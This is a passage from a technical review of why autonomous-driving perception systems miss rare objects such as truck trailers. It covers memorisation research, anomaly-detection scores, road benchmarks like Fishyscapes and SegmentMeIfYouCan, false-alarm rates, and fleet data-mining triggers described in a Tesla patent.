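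*Li-ViP3D++* (2026) reports weak results for trailers and bicycles and attributes the differences between classes largely to class imbalance. But in the table, buses have fewer boxes than trailers and score much higher, which casts doubt on that explanation. *CRAFT* (2022), a study of a camera and radar detector, suggests that trailers are harder to detect because they are often parked near buildings and parts of them block other parts from view, whereas buses are mostly out on the road. On average, a trailer returned 38.3 radar points and a bus 89.0, although they are similar in size.

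The scoring rule may also lower the scores for trailers. On nuScenes, a detection counts as correct if its centre is within a set distance of the real centre, and the score averages the results for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. A detector that sees only the back doors of a 16-metre trailer must estimate where the middle is. If the estimate is three metres off, the detection fails at three of the four limits, even if the label is correct. A low score may therefore reflect errors in position rather than in recognition.

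The score also depends on which trailers are in the evaluation set. *DGFusion* scored 64.5 for trailers on the test set and 43.2 on the validation set, a difference as large as the whole improvement since 2019.

A better way to test for scarcity is to train the same detector on different amounts of data. Tsujimoto (2025) did this in *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection*, training the lidar detector CenterPoint on random subsets of nuScenes.

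| Share of training data | Car | Trailer | Construction vehicle | Motorcycle | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.3 | 26.1 | 5.9 | 24.8 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 81.1 | 28.2 | 8.8 | 31.1 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 84.9 | 31.8 | 15.7 | 55.3 | 37.4 |

Ten times as much data raised the bicycle score almost ninefold but the trailer score by only a fifth. More data of the same kind would probably help bicycles much more than trailers. Data showing different views might still help trailers, because a larger random sample mostly adds more of the views the smaller one already had.

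### What a network learns from one example

Engineers often have only one or two recordings of an odd object. Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues on theoretical grounds that even a single picture can teach a network something. If the images come from many groups, most of them rare, then many groups will appear exactly once in the training set, and a network can get such a group right only by memorising the label of its one example. Statistically, a useful single example looks the same as a mislabelled picture, so a network that reaches the best possible accuracy will memorise both.

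The theory had little experimental support until Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested it on standard image collections. They defined the memorisation of a training image as

P(correct with the image in the training set) − P(correct with the image left out)

A picture's score is the difference between how often networks label it correctly after training on it and how often they do otherwise. If those rates are 95% and 15%, the score is 0.8. The researchers trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs. For each image, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that hadn't. This avoided leaving out one image at a time, which would have taken millions of training runs. The researchers did the same with 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes.

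About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The memorised images therefore contributed more to accuracy than average, even though they included outliers and wrong labels.

Feldman and Zhang then searched for memorised training images that raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 points. On CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 such training-test pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images. For 774 of those test images, only one training image had an effect that large. When they removed the training images in these pairs, accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72% to 45%, while overall accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 73.5%.

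Some of this is an artefact of how people collect pictures. The strongest pairs, those with an effect above 40 points, were almost all near-duplicates or photographs from the same session. But they made up less than a fifth of all pairs, and most of the other pairs showed different objects that looked alike.

If an engineer has only one recording of an overturned tanker, adding it to the training data may fix the network's output for tankers that look much the same, but perhaps for nothing else. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised examples can also help a network handle new combinations of rare features. However, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that memorisation can lower accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that the theoretical results may not carry over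 to more typical datasets.

### Unfamiliar places

A network can be trained on plenty of examples of an object and still mislabel it if those examples all share a background. Wildlife cameras are convenient for studying this because each one photographs the same patch of ground for months. For *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Sara Beery and colleagues collected images from twenty of these cameras, trained networks on some locations, and tested them on both those locations and new ones. A classifier mislabelled 19% of the images from familiar locations and 41% of those from new ones. Cropping each image to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%.

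Even with most of the background cropped out, the error rate more than doubled at new locations, so scenery alone cannot explain the increase. Lighting, camera angle and the mix of species also change from place to place.

Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, attribute the worst failures in new regions to both changed backgrounds and species missing from the training data. Adding pictures of familiar animals in new scenery would fill only the first gap. Their solution uses a general detector to find any animal, then a classifier trained on a smaller set of local images to name the species.

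Large pretrained models have not solved the problem. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the images from 2018, and pictures from the Serengeti, to test how well a model performs in a different part of the world.

### Strange poses and missing texture

In 2020, a Tesla in Taiwan hit an ordinary box truck that was lying on its side. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) studied this kind of failure by rendering three-dimensional models of familiar objects from every direction. The networks easily recognised the objects in their usual poses, but mislabelled them in 97% of possible poses.

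Alcorn and colleagues also tested other networks on the poses that had fooled Inception-v3. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs as Inception-v3 got 99.9% and 99.4% of them wrong. YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different collection, got 75.5% wrong. These shared errors suggest that the cause lay mainly in the photographs, not in any one network's design. The 97% figure gives a truck standing on its nose the same weight as one seen from slightly above, so it doesn't measure how often the network would fail on real roads.

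Later networks have improved at this unevenly. In *A Comparison Between Humans and AI at Recognizing Objects in Unusual Poses* (2024), Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues found that most leading vision networks, as well as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, still did badly on unusual poses. Gemini 1.5 was the exception. Much stronger models have appeared since, so large general models probably do better on unusual poses now, but the small networks in cars may not have improved as much.

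Networks can also learn the wrong cue from familiar objects. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) made pictures that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, and ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, chose it 22% of the time. The team then retrained the network on photographs repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless as a clue. The retrained network chose the shape 81% of the time, so the bias had come largely from the data.

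Scale has the same effect. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) reported in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* that their largest model chose the shape 87% of the time. Pretraining has closed most of the gap on this test. A blank trailer is a different problem because its side has hardly any texture and its outline may be faint, but a network that depends on texture would do especially badly on it.

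### Rare subtypes behind a good average

A network can score well on a class overall but badly on one kind of object within it. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. One of their examples was a network that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. It scored 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

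They then divided the patients with a collapsed lung by whether the X-ray showed a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The network scored 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the positive cases in the test set had a drain, so the average score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The network had probably learned to detect the tube as well as the collapsed lung, which makes this an example of misleading context as much as of a rare subtype.

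Road datasets hide subtypes in the same way. *SemLT3D* (Vo, Vo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard nuScenes test merges children, police officers, construction workers and others into a single pedestrian class. *DGFusion* scores 90.1 on that class. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) kept the groups separate, and its detector scored 90.7 for adults but 29.8 for children. Two earlier methods scored 5.3 and 8.8 for children.

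These figures overstate the danger. If the detector labels a child as an adult, the test counts an error, but the car still detects a person and can brake. The label matters mainly for predicting what the child will do next. For safety, engineers would also want to know how often the detector misses a person entirely.

A detector's average score across classes also rises if researchers drop the hard ones. *nuCarla* (2025), a simulated counterpart to the real nuScenes dataset, has no trailers or construction vehicles. BEVFormer, a camera-only detector, scores 17.2 on trailers and 12.9 on construction vehicles in nuScenes. The paper gives the absence of these classes as one reason detectors score higher in the simulation.

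### How much pretraining helps with rare classes

The web contains many more pictures of strollers and ambulances than any driving dataset, so *FOMO-3D* fills gaps in the driving data with a detector trained on web images. The detector, OWLv2, learned from over 10 billion pairs of web images and text, and *FOMO-3D* combines its candidate boxes with lidar. Yang and colleagues also built a version with a detector trained only on driving images. They sorted the 18 nuScenes classes into three groups by how common they are.

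| Version | Common classes | Medium classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | 76.3 | 45.1 | 10.6 |
| With a detector trained on driving images | 80.1 | 55.6 | 12.2 |
| With OWLv2 | 79.9 | 59.6 | 27.6 |

The web-trained detector more than doubled the score for rare classes and made no real difference to common ones, as one would expect if the driving data lacked examples of the rare classes. The two detectors also differ in size and design, so some of the gain may come from those differences. *FOMO-3D* is too slow to run in a moving car, so Yang and colleagues suggest using it to label recordings afterwards.

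*SemLT3D* takes only camera images as input and uses knowledge from CLIP, a network trained on web images and their captions. With a small backbone (the part of the network that extracts features), the method raised the score for rare classes from 3.2 to 6.0 but lowered the score for common classes from 53.3 to 50.9. Replacing the backbone with a large pretrained transformer raised the two scores to 20.8 and 62.1. The larger backbone seems to have helped more than the method, but Vo and colleagues don't report how that backbone performs without the method.

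Pretraining has therefore narrowed the gap between rare and common road objects, but even the best of these systems scores 27.6 on rare classes and 79.9 on common ones. Pretraining can also introduce new errors. Yang and colleagues warn that web text may describe trucks and trailers in similar terms, so a detector trained on it may confuse the two, which a driving dataset labels separately.

### A procedure for diagnosing a missed object

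A missed object has five likely explanations, and engineers can test for each before they collect new data. It makes sense to run the tests that take minutes first.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative image | Show the recorded frames to people who don't know what was there | They cannot find or name the object | Another sensor, or a limit on when the system may drive |
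| Missing class | Check the list of classes and the labelling instructions | No class covers the object | Add a class, or an output for unknown obstacles |
| Wrong labels | Find the most similar objects in the training set and check their labels | Many have a wrong label or none | Correct the labels and retrain |
| Rare subtype | Measure recall for each subtype in ordinary surroundings | It is low for this subtype alone | Add varied examples of the subtype |
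| Misleading context | Test the object in other surroundings, and common objects in these | The network finds the object elsewhere | Add examples that break the link between object and setting |

The image may not have contained enough information to identify the object. To test this, people should try to name the object from the same frames the network received, at the same resolution and without zooming in on it. If they can, the image was good enough and the error has another cause.

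Engineers can automate a second check with lidar. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on nuScenes and recorded which of them found each object.

| Objects | Both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 46.5% | 2.9% | 24.2% | 26.4% |
| Traffic cones | 30.2% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 38.7% |
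| All within 10 m | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| All beyond 50 m | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% |

If only the lidar detector finds an object, the camera image or the camera network is at fault, and inspecting the frames will usually reveal which. If neither finds it, the object may be far away or mostly hidden. Both detectors miss most objects beyond 50 metres, and collecting more pictures of distant specks is unlikely to help much. However, Cao and colleagues counted a detection only if its box overlapped the real one when viewed from above. Distance is hard to estimate from a camera image, so some of the camera's "misses" were probably objects that the network had recognised but put in the wrong place.

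The network's confidence doesn't show whether a class is missing from the dataset, because networks can be very confident about objects they have never encountered. The written labeling instructions matter as much as the list of classes. For example, a dataset may have a "trailer" class whose instructions cover only trailers attached to a truck, which leaves no correct label for a trailer parked on its own.

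Just before its final layer, a network represents each object as a list of numbers, and objects it processes in similar ways get similar lists. To check for wrong labels, engineers can find, say, the 50 training objects whose lists are closest to that of the missed object and inspect their labels by eye. For a detector, the search should include regions with no box, in case the annotators missed a similar object there.

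Such gaps can be a deliberate result of the labelling rules. The nuScenes annotators marked an object only if at least one lidar or radar point fell on it, so a distant truck that is clearly visible in the photograph may have no box.

Engineers can test whether bad labels caused the miss by retraining the model without the suspect images. If the missed object's score rises, the bad labels were lowering it. This applies Feldman and Zhang's measure to one group of images, so it takes a few training runs instead of thousands.

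A rare subtype is easy to confuse with a misleading context, because an unusual object often turns up in an unusual place. Varying the object's appearance and its surroundings one at a time can show which is causing the error. Suppose a detector finds 95% of trailers seen from behind, both in depots and at junctions. If it finds 40% of side-on trailers in both places, the side view is the problem. If it finds 90% of them in depots but 40% at junctions, it can recognise the side view, but something about the junctions makes it miss trailers seen from that angle.

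With only 40 trailers in each group and a recall near 50%, a difference of up to 22 percentage points between two groups could easily be chance. Engineers who don't have enough real images can paste objects into other scenes, as long as they also test how much the pasting changes the scores.

Before paying for thousands of new labels, engineers can test the diagnosis with a small batch. They add 100 images of side-on trailers to the training set, retrain the network, and measure its recall on side-on trailers from other places. For comparison, they retrain a second network with 100 extra frames chosen at random. If both networks improve equally, a lack of side views probably did not cause the error.

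Each version needs several training runs, because results vary by chance and a single run could make a useless remedy look successful. *DGFusion* reports that the average score of a detector called BEVFusion varied by 2.9 points in either direction between repeated tests on the smallest version of nuScenes.

An error may have more than one cause. Suppose the detector misses 28 of 40 side-on trailers, though people can see all 40 in the images. The training set contains only nine side views, and six of those are unlabeled. Side views are rare, but the labels need fixing before more are added. Otherwise, the unlabeled trailers would keep training the network to treat that shape as background, counteracting the new examples.

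## Detecting objects that belong to no trained class

A detector trained only on cars, trucks and buses cannot output "sofa", and engineers cannot list everything that might fall off a truck. But a car's vision system can compute an anomaly score, a number that estimates how much an object or pixel differs from the training data. When the score is high, the car can slow down or save the image for engineers to label.

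The best anomaly scores now detect nearly all the pixels of unfamiliar objects in some standard road-image tests. Turning those scores into an alarm that a car can act on is much harder, because a car processes tens of thousands of images an hour and hardly any contain an unknown obstacle.

### Why softmax confidence is a poor alarm

A network's low confidence is the obvious anomaly score, but it can fail because softmax divides the full probability among the known classes even when the object belongs to none of them. Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019), in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, give the example of a leading segmentation network labelling a tiger in a street scene "person" with high confidence.

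Confidence can even rise as the input gets stranger. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks that replace negative sums with zero, as most convolutional networks do. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. If all the pixel values are multiplied by a growing factor, the input eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, each class score changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes change at exactly the same rate, the gap between the highest score and the rest grows without limit.

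Suppose the scores for truck, car and bus start at 2, 1 and 0 and grow in proportion to α.

| α | Truck | Car | Bus | Probability of truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.665 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.867 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.99995 |

The probability approaches 1 even though the network has learned nothing about such inputs. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to make networks less confident, delays this but does not prevent it.

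Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to real images, because pixel values have a maximum. But they found the same problem in experiments on images. They scaled up random noise until the networks classified it with high confidence, then brought the pixel values back into the valid range. Normally trained networks still classified at least 98.7% of the resulting images with more than 95% confidence.

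They also tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Its average confidence was 0.95 on new pictures of the same kinds and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers. A threshold that accepted 95% of the new animal and vehicle pictures also accepted 78% of the house-number photographs.

The team then trained the network to be unsure about noise. Its average confidence fell to 0.26 on house numbers but stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, which has pictures of other objects that look similar to the training images. An unknown object on a road is more like the CIFAR-100 pictures, because it appears in the same kind of photograph as the known objects.

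### Five ways to score unfamiliarity

The simplest anomaly score uses the maximum softmax probability:

A = 1 − maxₖ pₖ

Flagging low-confidence predictions needs no retraining and almost no extra computation. However, it misses confident errors and raises false alarms wherever the network is uncertain between known classes, such as along the border between a truck and the sky, or on a van that could pass for a car.

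The energy score replaces the probabilities with the raw class scores zₖ:

E = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Familiar objects should have low energy because at least one class score is high. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as −8, −9 and −10, but the first set has an energy of −2.4 and the second 7.6, so energy detects objects that fit every class badly. An overconfident network can still give an unfamiliar object low energy. In the last row of the table above, the energy is about −20, which would make the strangest input look the most familiar. Ordinary training also does not set the overall level of the scores, because softmax depends only on their differences. Many energy-based methods therefore also train the network to give high energy to examples of unfamiliar objects.

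Another approach measures distance in feature space, using f, the list of numbers that represents an object or patch just before the final layer. Engineers compute the average list μₖ for each class and a matrix S that describes how the numbers usually vary. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

D = minₖ (f − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μₖ)

The matrix gives unusual differences more weight. If a number typically varies by 3, a difference of 3 adds 1 to the distance, but if it typically varies by 0.5, the same difference adds 36. Some methods replace the distance with a learned estimate of how common each list of features is.

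Harmless unfamiliar features, such as snow or a different kind of asphalt, also increase the distance. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) tested a learned density method on 327 images of obstacles on varied road surfaces. The method missed 145 of the 388 obstacles, which was close to the best methods, but it also produced 10,972 false detections, about 34 per image.

Better features have made this approach competitive again. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) estimates density from the features of DINOv3, a large vision network pretrained without labels. In a simplified version with a convolutional network, DINOv3 features gave an average precision of 68.7, compared with 51.9 for features from a network of the same design trained on labelled ImageNet photographs.

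Ensembles look for disagreement. Engineers train T networks separately, run them all on the same image, and compute

I = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ), where H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₜ is the set of probabilities from network t, and p̄ is their average. H measures uncertainty, so I is high when each network gives one class a high probability but the networks favor different classes. If one network gives truck 90% and car 10%, and another gives the reverse, I is 0.37. If both give 50% to each class, I is zero because their predictions are identical, even though both are uncertain.

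The main weakness of ensembles is that networks trained on the same images tend to make the same mistakes, as the classifiers did in the pose experiments by Alcorn and colleagues. An ensemble also multiplies the computation. On the web images in SegmentMeIfYouCan, the ensemble had an average precision of 17.7, compared with 28.0 for plain softmax confidence. Blum and colleagues had more success with a variant that needs less computation, which runs one network several times with random parts switched off. On real images of small obstacles, it scored 9.8 against 1.8 for softmax, but the changes to the network lowered its accuracy on known classes from 80.3% to 73.8%.

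Mask-based methods judge whole regions. The network proposes a set of masks, each covering one object or surface, and gives each mask class probabilities that include "no object". A common anomaly score for pixel x is

A(x) = 1 − maxₖ Σᵢ pᵢ(k) mᵢ(x)

where mᵢ(x) is how strongly mask i covers the pixel, from 0 to 1, and pᵢ(k) is the probability that the mask belongs to known class k. Suppose a mask covers a loose tyre with strength 0.9, but the network gives it only a 20% probability of being a car and less for every other known class. If no other mask covers the tyre, its score is 1 − 0.18 = 0.82.

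These methods raise fewer false alarms along the borders between familiar objects because the network classifies regions. They miss an object if the mask for a known surface includes it, for example if the road mask covers a plank lying on the road. They can also fail badly in unfamiliar places.

### What the road benchmarks contain

Fishyscapes has artificial and real images. Blum and colleagues made the Static set by pasting objects such as cows, sofas and aeroplanes into Cityscapes street scenes. The Web set uses new objects from the internet, so developers cannot tune their methods to a fixed list. The Lost & Found set has real photographs of small obstacles on German roads, and its test set has 275 images.

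The benchmark's main measure is average precision over pixels. Another is the false-positive rate at 95% recall, which is the share of ordinary pixels that a method flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of anomalous pixels.

Softmax confidence had an average precision of 12.9 on Static and 1.8 on Lost & Found, where random guessing would score 0.3. The best early methods reached 62.1 on Static and 34.3 on Lost & Found. One density method fell from 78.9 to 41.9 between two versions of the Web set after the team improved how it blended objects into the scenes, apparently because the method had been responding partly to the editing.

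*OoDDINO* (2025) reports 95.3 on Static and 93.1 on Lost & Found. It also reports 40.3 for softmax on Lost & Found, far above the original 1.8, so its results are not directly comparable with the original ones. The improvement over softmax within its own comparison is still large.

SegmentMeIfYouCan uses only real images. Its anomaly track has 100 photographs from the web, with 26 types of unfamiliar object that can appear anywhere in the scene. Its obstacle track has 327 images and scores only the road area, where any object counts as an obstacle, whether or not its class is known. This avoids having to decide whether an odd van belongs to a new class. The table gives average precision, with the false-positive rate at 95% recall in brackets. The first four rows come from Chan and colleagues and the last two from Delić and colleagues.

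| Method | Anomaly track | Obstacle track |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 28.0 (72.0%) | 15.7 (16.6%) |
| Mahalanobis distance | 20.0 (87.0%) | 20.9 (13.1%) |
| Ensemble | 17.7 (91.1%) | 1.1 (77.2%) |
| Maximised entropy | 85.5 (15.0%) | 85.1 (0.8%) |
| UNO, mask-based (2024) | 96.3 (2.0%) | 93.2 (0.2%) |
| SAFe, feature density (2026) | 95.9 (4.1%) | 95.5 (0.04%) |

The largest improvement came with maximised entropy, which trains the network to spread its probabilities evenly over the known classes when shown objects from an unrelated image collection. Training on unfamiliar objects may now be less necessary. SAFe doesn't use it, and *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 92.8 on the anomaly track with a method that needs no retraining.

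Large objects count for more in pixel scores, since one cow close to the camera can cover more pixels than fifty distant bricks. On a version of the obstacle track that requires a separate outline for each object, SAFe's average precision is 41.7, the highest of the methods compared but less than half its pixel score.

*CODA*, by Li, Chen and colleagues, scores detectors on the boxes they draw around unusual objects. It contains 1,500 scenes from three driving datasets, with 5,937 marked objects in 34 classes, including dogs, strollers and traffic cones. Trailers are the most common class in the part taken from the KITTI dataset. The benchmark uses average recall because annotators marked only the unusual objects, so precision would penalise a detector for correctly finding ordinary cars. Recall is averaged over a range of required overlaps between predicted and marked boxes, so loosely fitting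 boxes also lower the score.

The best detector had an average recall of 12.8%, or 23.2% if boxes that half-overlapped an object counted as detections. ORE, a detector that uses an energy score to label objects as "unknown", reached 8.3%, compared with 6.8% for the ordinary Faster R-CNN trained on the same data. These results date from 2022, and detectors pretrained on web images would probably do better now. But in *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) tested lidar-based and other 3D systems on 52 newer scenes, some in snow or at night, and still found objects unseen in training to be "a major challenge".

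### When the roads change

Most of the methods in the table learned what is normal from Cityscapes, which shows tidy European streets in good weather. Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, in *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, tested leading methods on crowded Indian roads, where the anomalies included animals, tyres and piles of sand. They trained each method once on Indian roads and once on Cityscapes. These are the results for UNO on still images:

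| | Trained on Indian roads | Trained on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 71.4 | 55.5 |
| Ordinary pixels flagged at 95% recall | 3.0% | 92.9% |
| Anomalous pixels found when flagging 5% of ordinary ones | 96.9% | 79.1% |

The bottom row shows that the Cityscapes version still finds about four-fifths of anomalous pixels at a moderate threshold. Many of the rest score so low that UNO can catch them only by flagging nearly the whole image, which explains the 92.9%.

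SAFe does better when trained on Cityscapes and tested on the same Indian images. It flags 16.9% of ordinary pixels at 95% recall, though its average precision is only 32.1. On the road surface alone, it flags 1.7% and its average precision is 93.8, apparently because roads look more alike around the world than roadsides do.

That is encouraging for detecting debris, but less so for detecting truck trailers. Obstacles in the SegmentMeIfYouCan track are surrounded by road in the image, while more than 90% of the trailer's side at Delray Beach would have been above the horizon. A method could therefore score perfectly on the obstacle track without having been tested on an object like that trailer.

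### From benchmark scores to false alarms per hour

In a frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels with road covering about 39% of it, a false-positive rate of 0.04% amounts to about 320 road pixels. The false positives could form six false objects in every image, each about 50 pixels, the smallest size that SegmentMeIfYouCan counts on the obstacle track. They could also form one patch of 32,000 pixels in every hundredth image, or a harmless fringe around real obstacles. A car would behave very differently in each case, but the pixel rate is the same in all three.

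Counts of false objects are more useful. With maximised entropy, the best early method on the obstacle track, Chan and colleagues counted 151 false objects in 327 images, while the method missed 136 of the 388 real obstacles. If a car analysed 10 images a second and had the same error rate, the number of false objects per hour would be

151 / 327 × 10 × 3,600 ≈ 16,600

Many of these would be the same shadow or patch of tar in successive images. If each lasted two seconds, or 20 images, there would be about 830 separate false alarms an hour, or one every four seconds. A method with a thousandth as many would still average nearly one an hour.

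This is a rough estimate. The researchers chose a threshold that balanced precision and recall, and a higher one would have produced fewer false alarms but more misses. The images also came from eight scenes, all with obstacles in them, so they do not represent ordinary driving.

Even a perfect result would prove little, because 327 images are only 33 seconds of driving at this rate. If a method raised no false alarms in them, and the images were independent, it could still raise false alarms in as many as one image in 110, or about 330 images an hour, at 95% confidence.

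False alarms are a bigger problem because real obstacles are rare. Suppose a car meets an unknown obstacle once every 100 hours, and its detector catches 95% of these obstacles but raises one false alarm an hour. Then fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) measured alarms over time for a related monitor that predicts whether a car's planned path will bring it too close to another road user. With one false alarm every two minutes, the best version caught 34% to 54% of the dangerous episodes, depending on the driving software. With one every 30 seconds, it caught 71% to 84%. The study could not measure a rate as low as one false alarm an hour because the nuScenes validation set contains only about 50 minutes of driving.

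### Slowing the car or saving the frame

If a car brakes hard at every alarm, its detector needs an extremely low false-alarm rate, because unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision. If engineers allowed one false stop per 1,000 hours, a detector processing 10 images a second could raise only one false alarm in 36 million images. Easing off the accelerator is less dangerous, so more false alarms could be allowed if the car responded that way, perhaps one every few hours.

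Misses matter too, because a missed obstacle may cause a crash. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) notes that a detector can avoid misses by raising an alarm all the time, so engineers have to limit both misses and false alarms. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a system that switches to a safe fallback manoeuvre when an alarm sounds. It uses recorded runs to set the alarm threshold so that the probability of a missed alarm stays below a chosen limit. The basic guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the recorded ones, which is least certain for edge cases.

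Requiring an alarm to persist over several images removes brief false alarms but delays the response to real obstacles. Five images at 10 a second take half a second, in which a car at 74 mph travels 17 metres. A shadow that looks like an obstacle for two seconds would still cause a false alarm.

Simulations can make automatic braking look better than it is. In the collision-risk study, braking when an alarm was raised cut the collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. But every simulated scenario was dangerous, so the test could not measure how often the car would brake unnecessarily on an ordinary drive.

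False alarms matter much less when a detector only saves frames for later review. Each one takes up some storage and a few seconds of an annotator's time, and engineers can rank the saved frames and review only as many as they can manage. Speed also matters less. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics processor, and a car at 74 mph would travel about 255 metres in that time. That is too slow for braking, but SAFe could still sort recordings overnight.

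The construction of CODA shows that this use can work even with many false alarms. For most of the dataset, Li and colleagues started with a million recorded scenes. Their software grouped the lidar points above the ground into objects, then discarded any object that a camera network labelled as background or recognised as a common class. About 100,000 scenes remained, and people kept 1,057 of them. They rejected about 99 of every 100 flagged scenes, but they didn't have to look at the other 900,000.

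Annotators can also review similar objects together. SAFe groups anomalies by their features. In *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation*, Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2022) estimate how often each type of anomaly occurs to decide which types should become new classes.

A fleet can collect examples of an unusual object even if its detector misses most of them, as long as the misses are random. If the fleet passes 20 overturned trucks in a month and the detector flags each with a probability of 30%, the chance of saving at least one example is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or 99.9%. But a larger fleet will not help if the detector always misses a certain kind of object.

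Systems that detect unknown objects could miss a truck trailer. To reduce false alarms, SAFe gives the lowest anomaly score to every pixel that a second network labels as road, pavement, terrain, vegetation or sky. The CODA software likewise removes objects that mostly overlap with background, including buildings, walls and sky. If either system mistook a pale trailer for sky, it would not flag the trailer, and engineers would have to find it another way, for instance by searching the recordings for trailers by name.

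## Searching recorded data for more examples of a rare case

Once engineers have traced a failure to a shortage of examples of something, such as truck trailers seen from the side, they need hundreds more. Randomly collected recordings contain very few. In a presentation transcribed as *Tesla Autonomy Day 2019*, Andrej Karpathy, who then led the training of Tesla's vision networks, said that a random request to customers' cars typically returned images of driving straight along a highway.

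Karpathy's example of a targeted search was a car carrying a bicycle on its back. Tesla's detector put one box around the car and another around the bicycle, although the two move as a single object. The engineers used a few such images to find similar ones across the fleet, a process called data mining. They labelled each car and its bicycle as one car and retrained the detector. Karpathy said this fixed the problem but gave no error rates.

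### Triggers in customers' cars

Cars record far more video than they can upload, so part of the search has to run in the car. There, a rule or small model called a trigger selects which moments to save and send. Some triggers respond to events, such as a driver taking over from the software, and others detect a particular object.

Karpathy described a design for the second kind in *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (2025), a European patent that Tesla filed in 2019. One of its examples is a loose tyre on the road:

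1. Engineers collect between 100 and 1,000 images of tyres on roads, along with images that contain none.
2. They run these images through the network already installed in the cars and save the output of one of its intermediate layers.
3. They train a small classifier to recognise tyres from that output.
4. They send the classifier to the cars wirelessly, and it runs there on the output of the same layer.
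5. Each car uploads the images that score above a threshold.
6. People discard the false finds and label the rest for training.

In the simplest version, the classifier computes

s = w · f + b

where f is the list of numbers from the intermediate layer, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The car's main network has already computed f, so the classifier adds very little work. According to the patent, a car could store 50 to 100 classifiers and run 20 to 40 of them at a time. To find small things such as shopping carts, the car can apply a classifier at every position in the image. Tesla could also add a classifier without changing the driving software, and start collecting pictures of, say, cobblestone roads within minutes.

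A trigger can have other conditions. A tunnel trigger might work only at dawn and dusk, or save at most one image every 30 minutes to avoid duplicates. If several cars report the same obstruction, the server can have every nearby car upload images, regardless of its classifier's score. This collects views from angles that the classifier would have missed.

Karpathy's talks suggest that the system Tesla actually used worked much as the patent describes. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* reports that Tesla found tens of thousands of new examples by searching for stop signs. When Karpathy spoke at a computer-vision conference in June 2021, Tesla had 221 triggers, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed.

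TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021) describes how Tesla used triggers. Engineers spent four months developing the triggers, which covered tunnel entrances, cars with objects on top, and conflicts between cameras or between camera and radar. They also ran the new network in shadow mode, in which it processed images in customers' cars but didn't control the cars. The engineers compared its output with the older network's output, the radar data and the driver's actions, then corrected the errors and added new data. After seven rounds, the dataset had a million ten-second videos. Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's AI chief, did not say how much human work the final corrections took.

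### How many finds are real

Even an accurate trigger returns mostly false finds when the object is rare enough. Suppose an object appears in one of every million frames, and engineers search ten million frames with a trigger that has 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Ten frames contain the object, and the trigger finds nine of them. It also selects 0.1% of the other frames, or about 10,000. The share of finds that are real is

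precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

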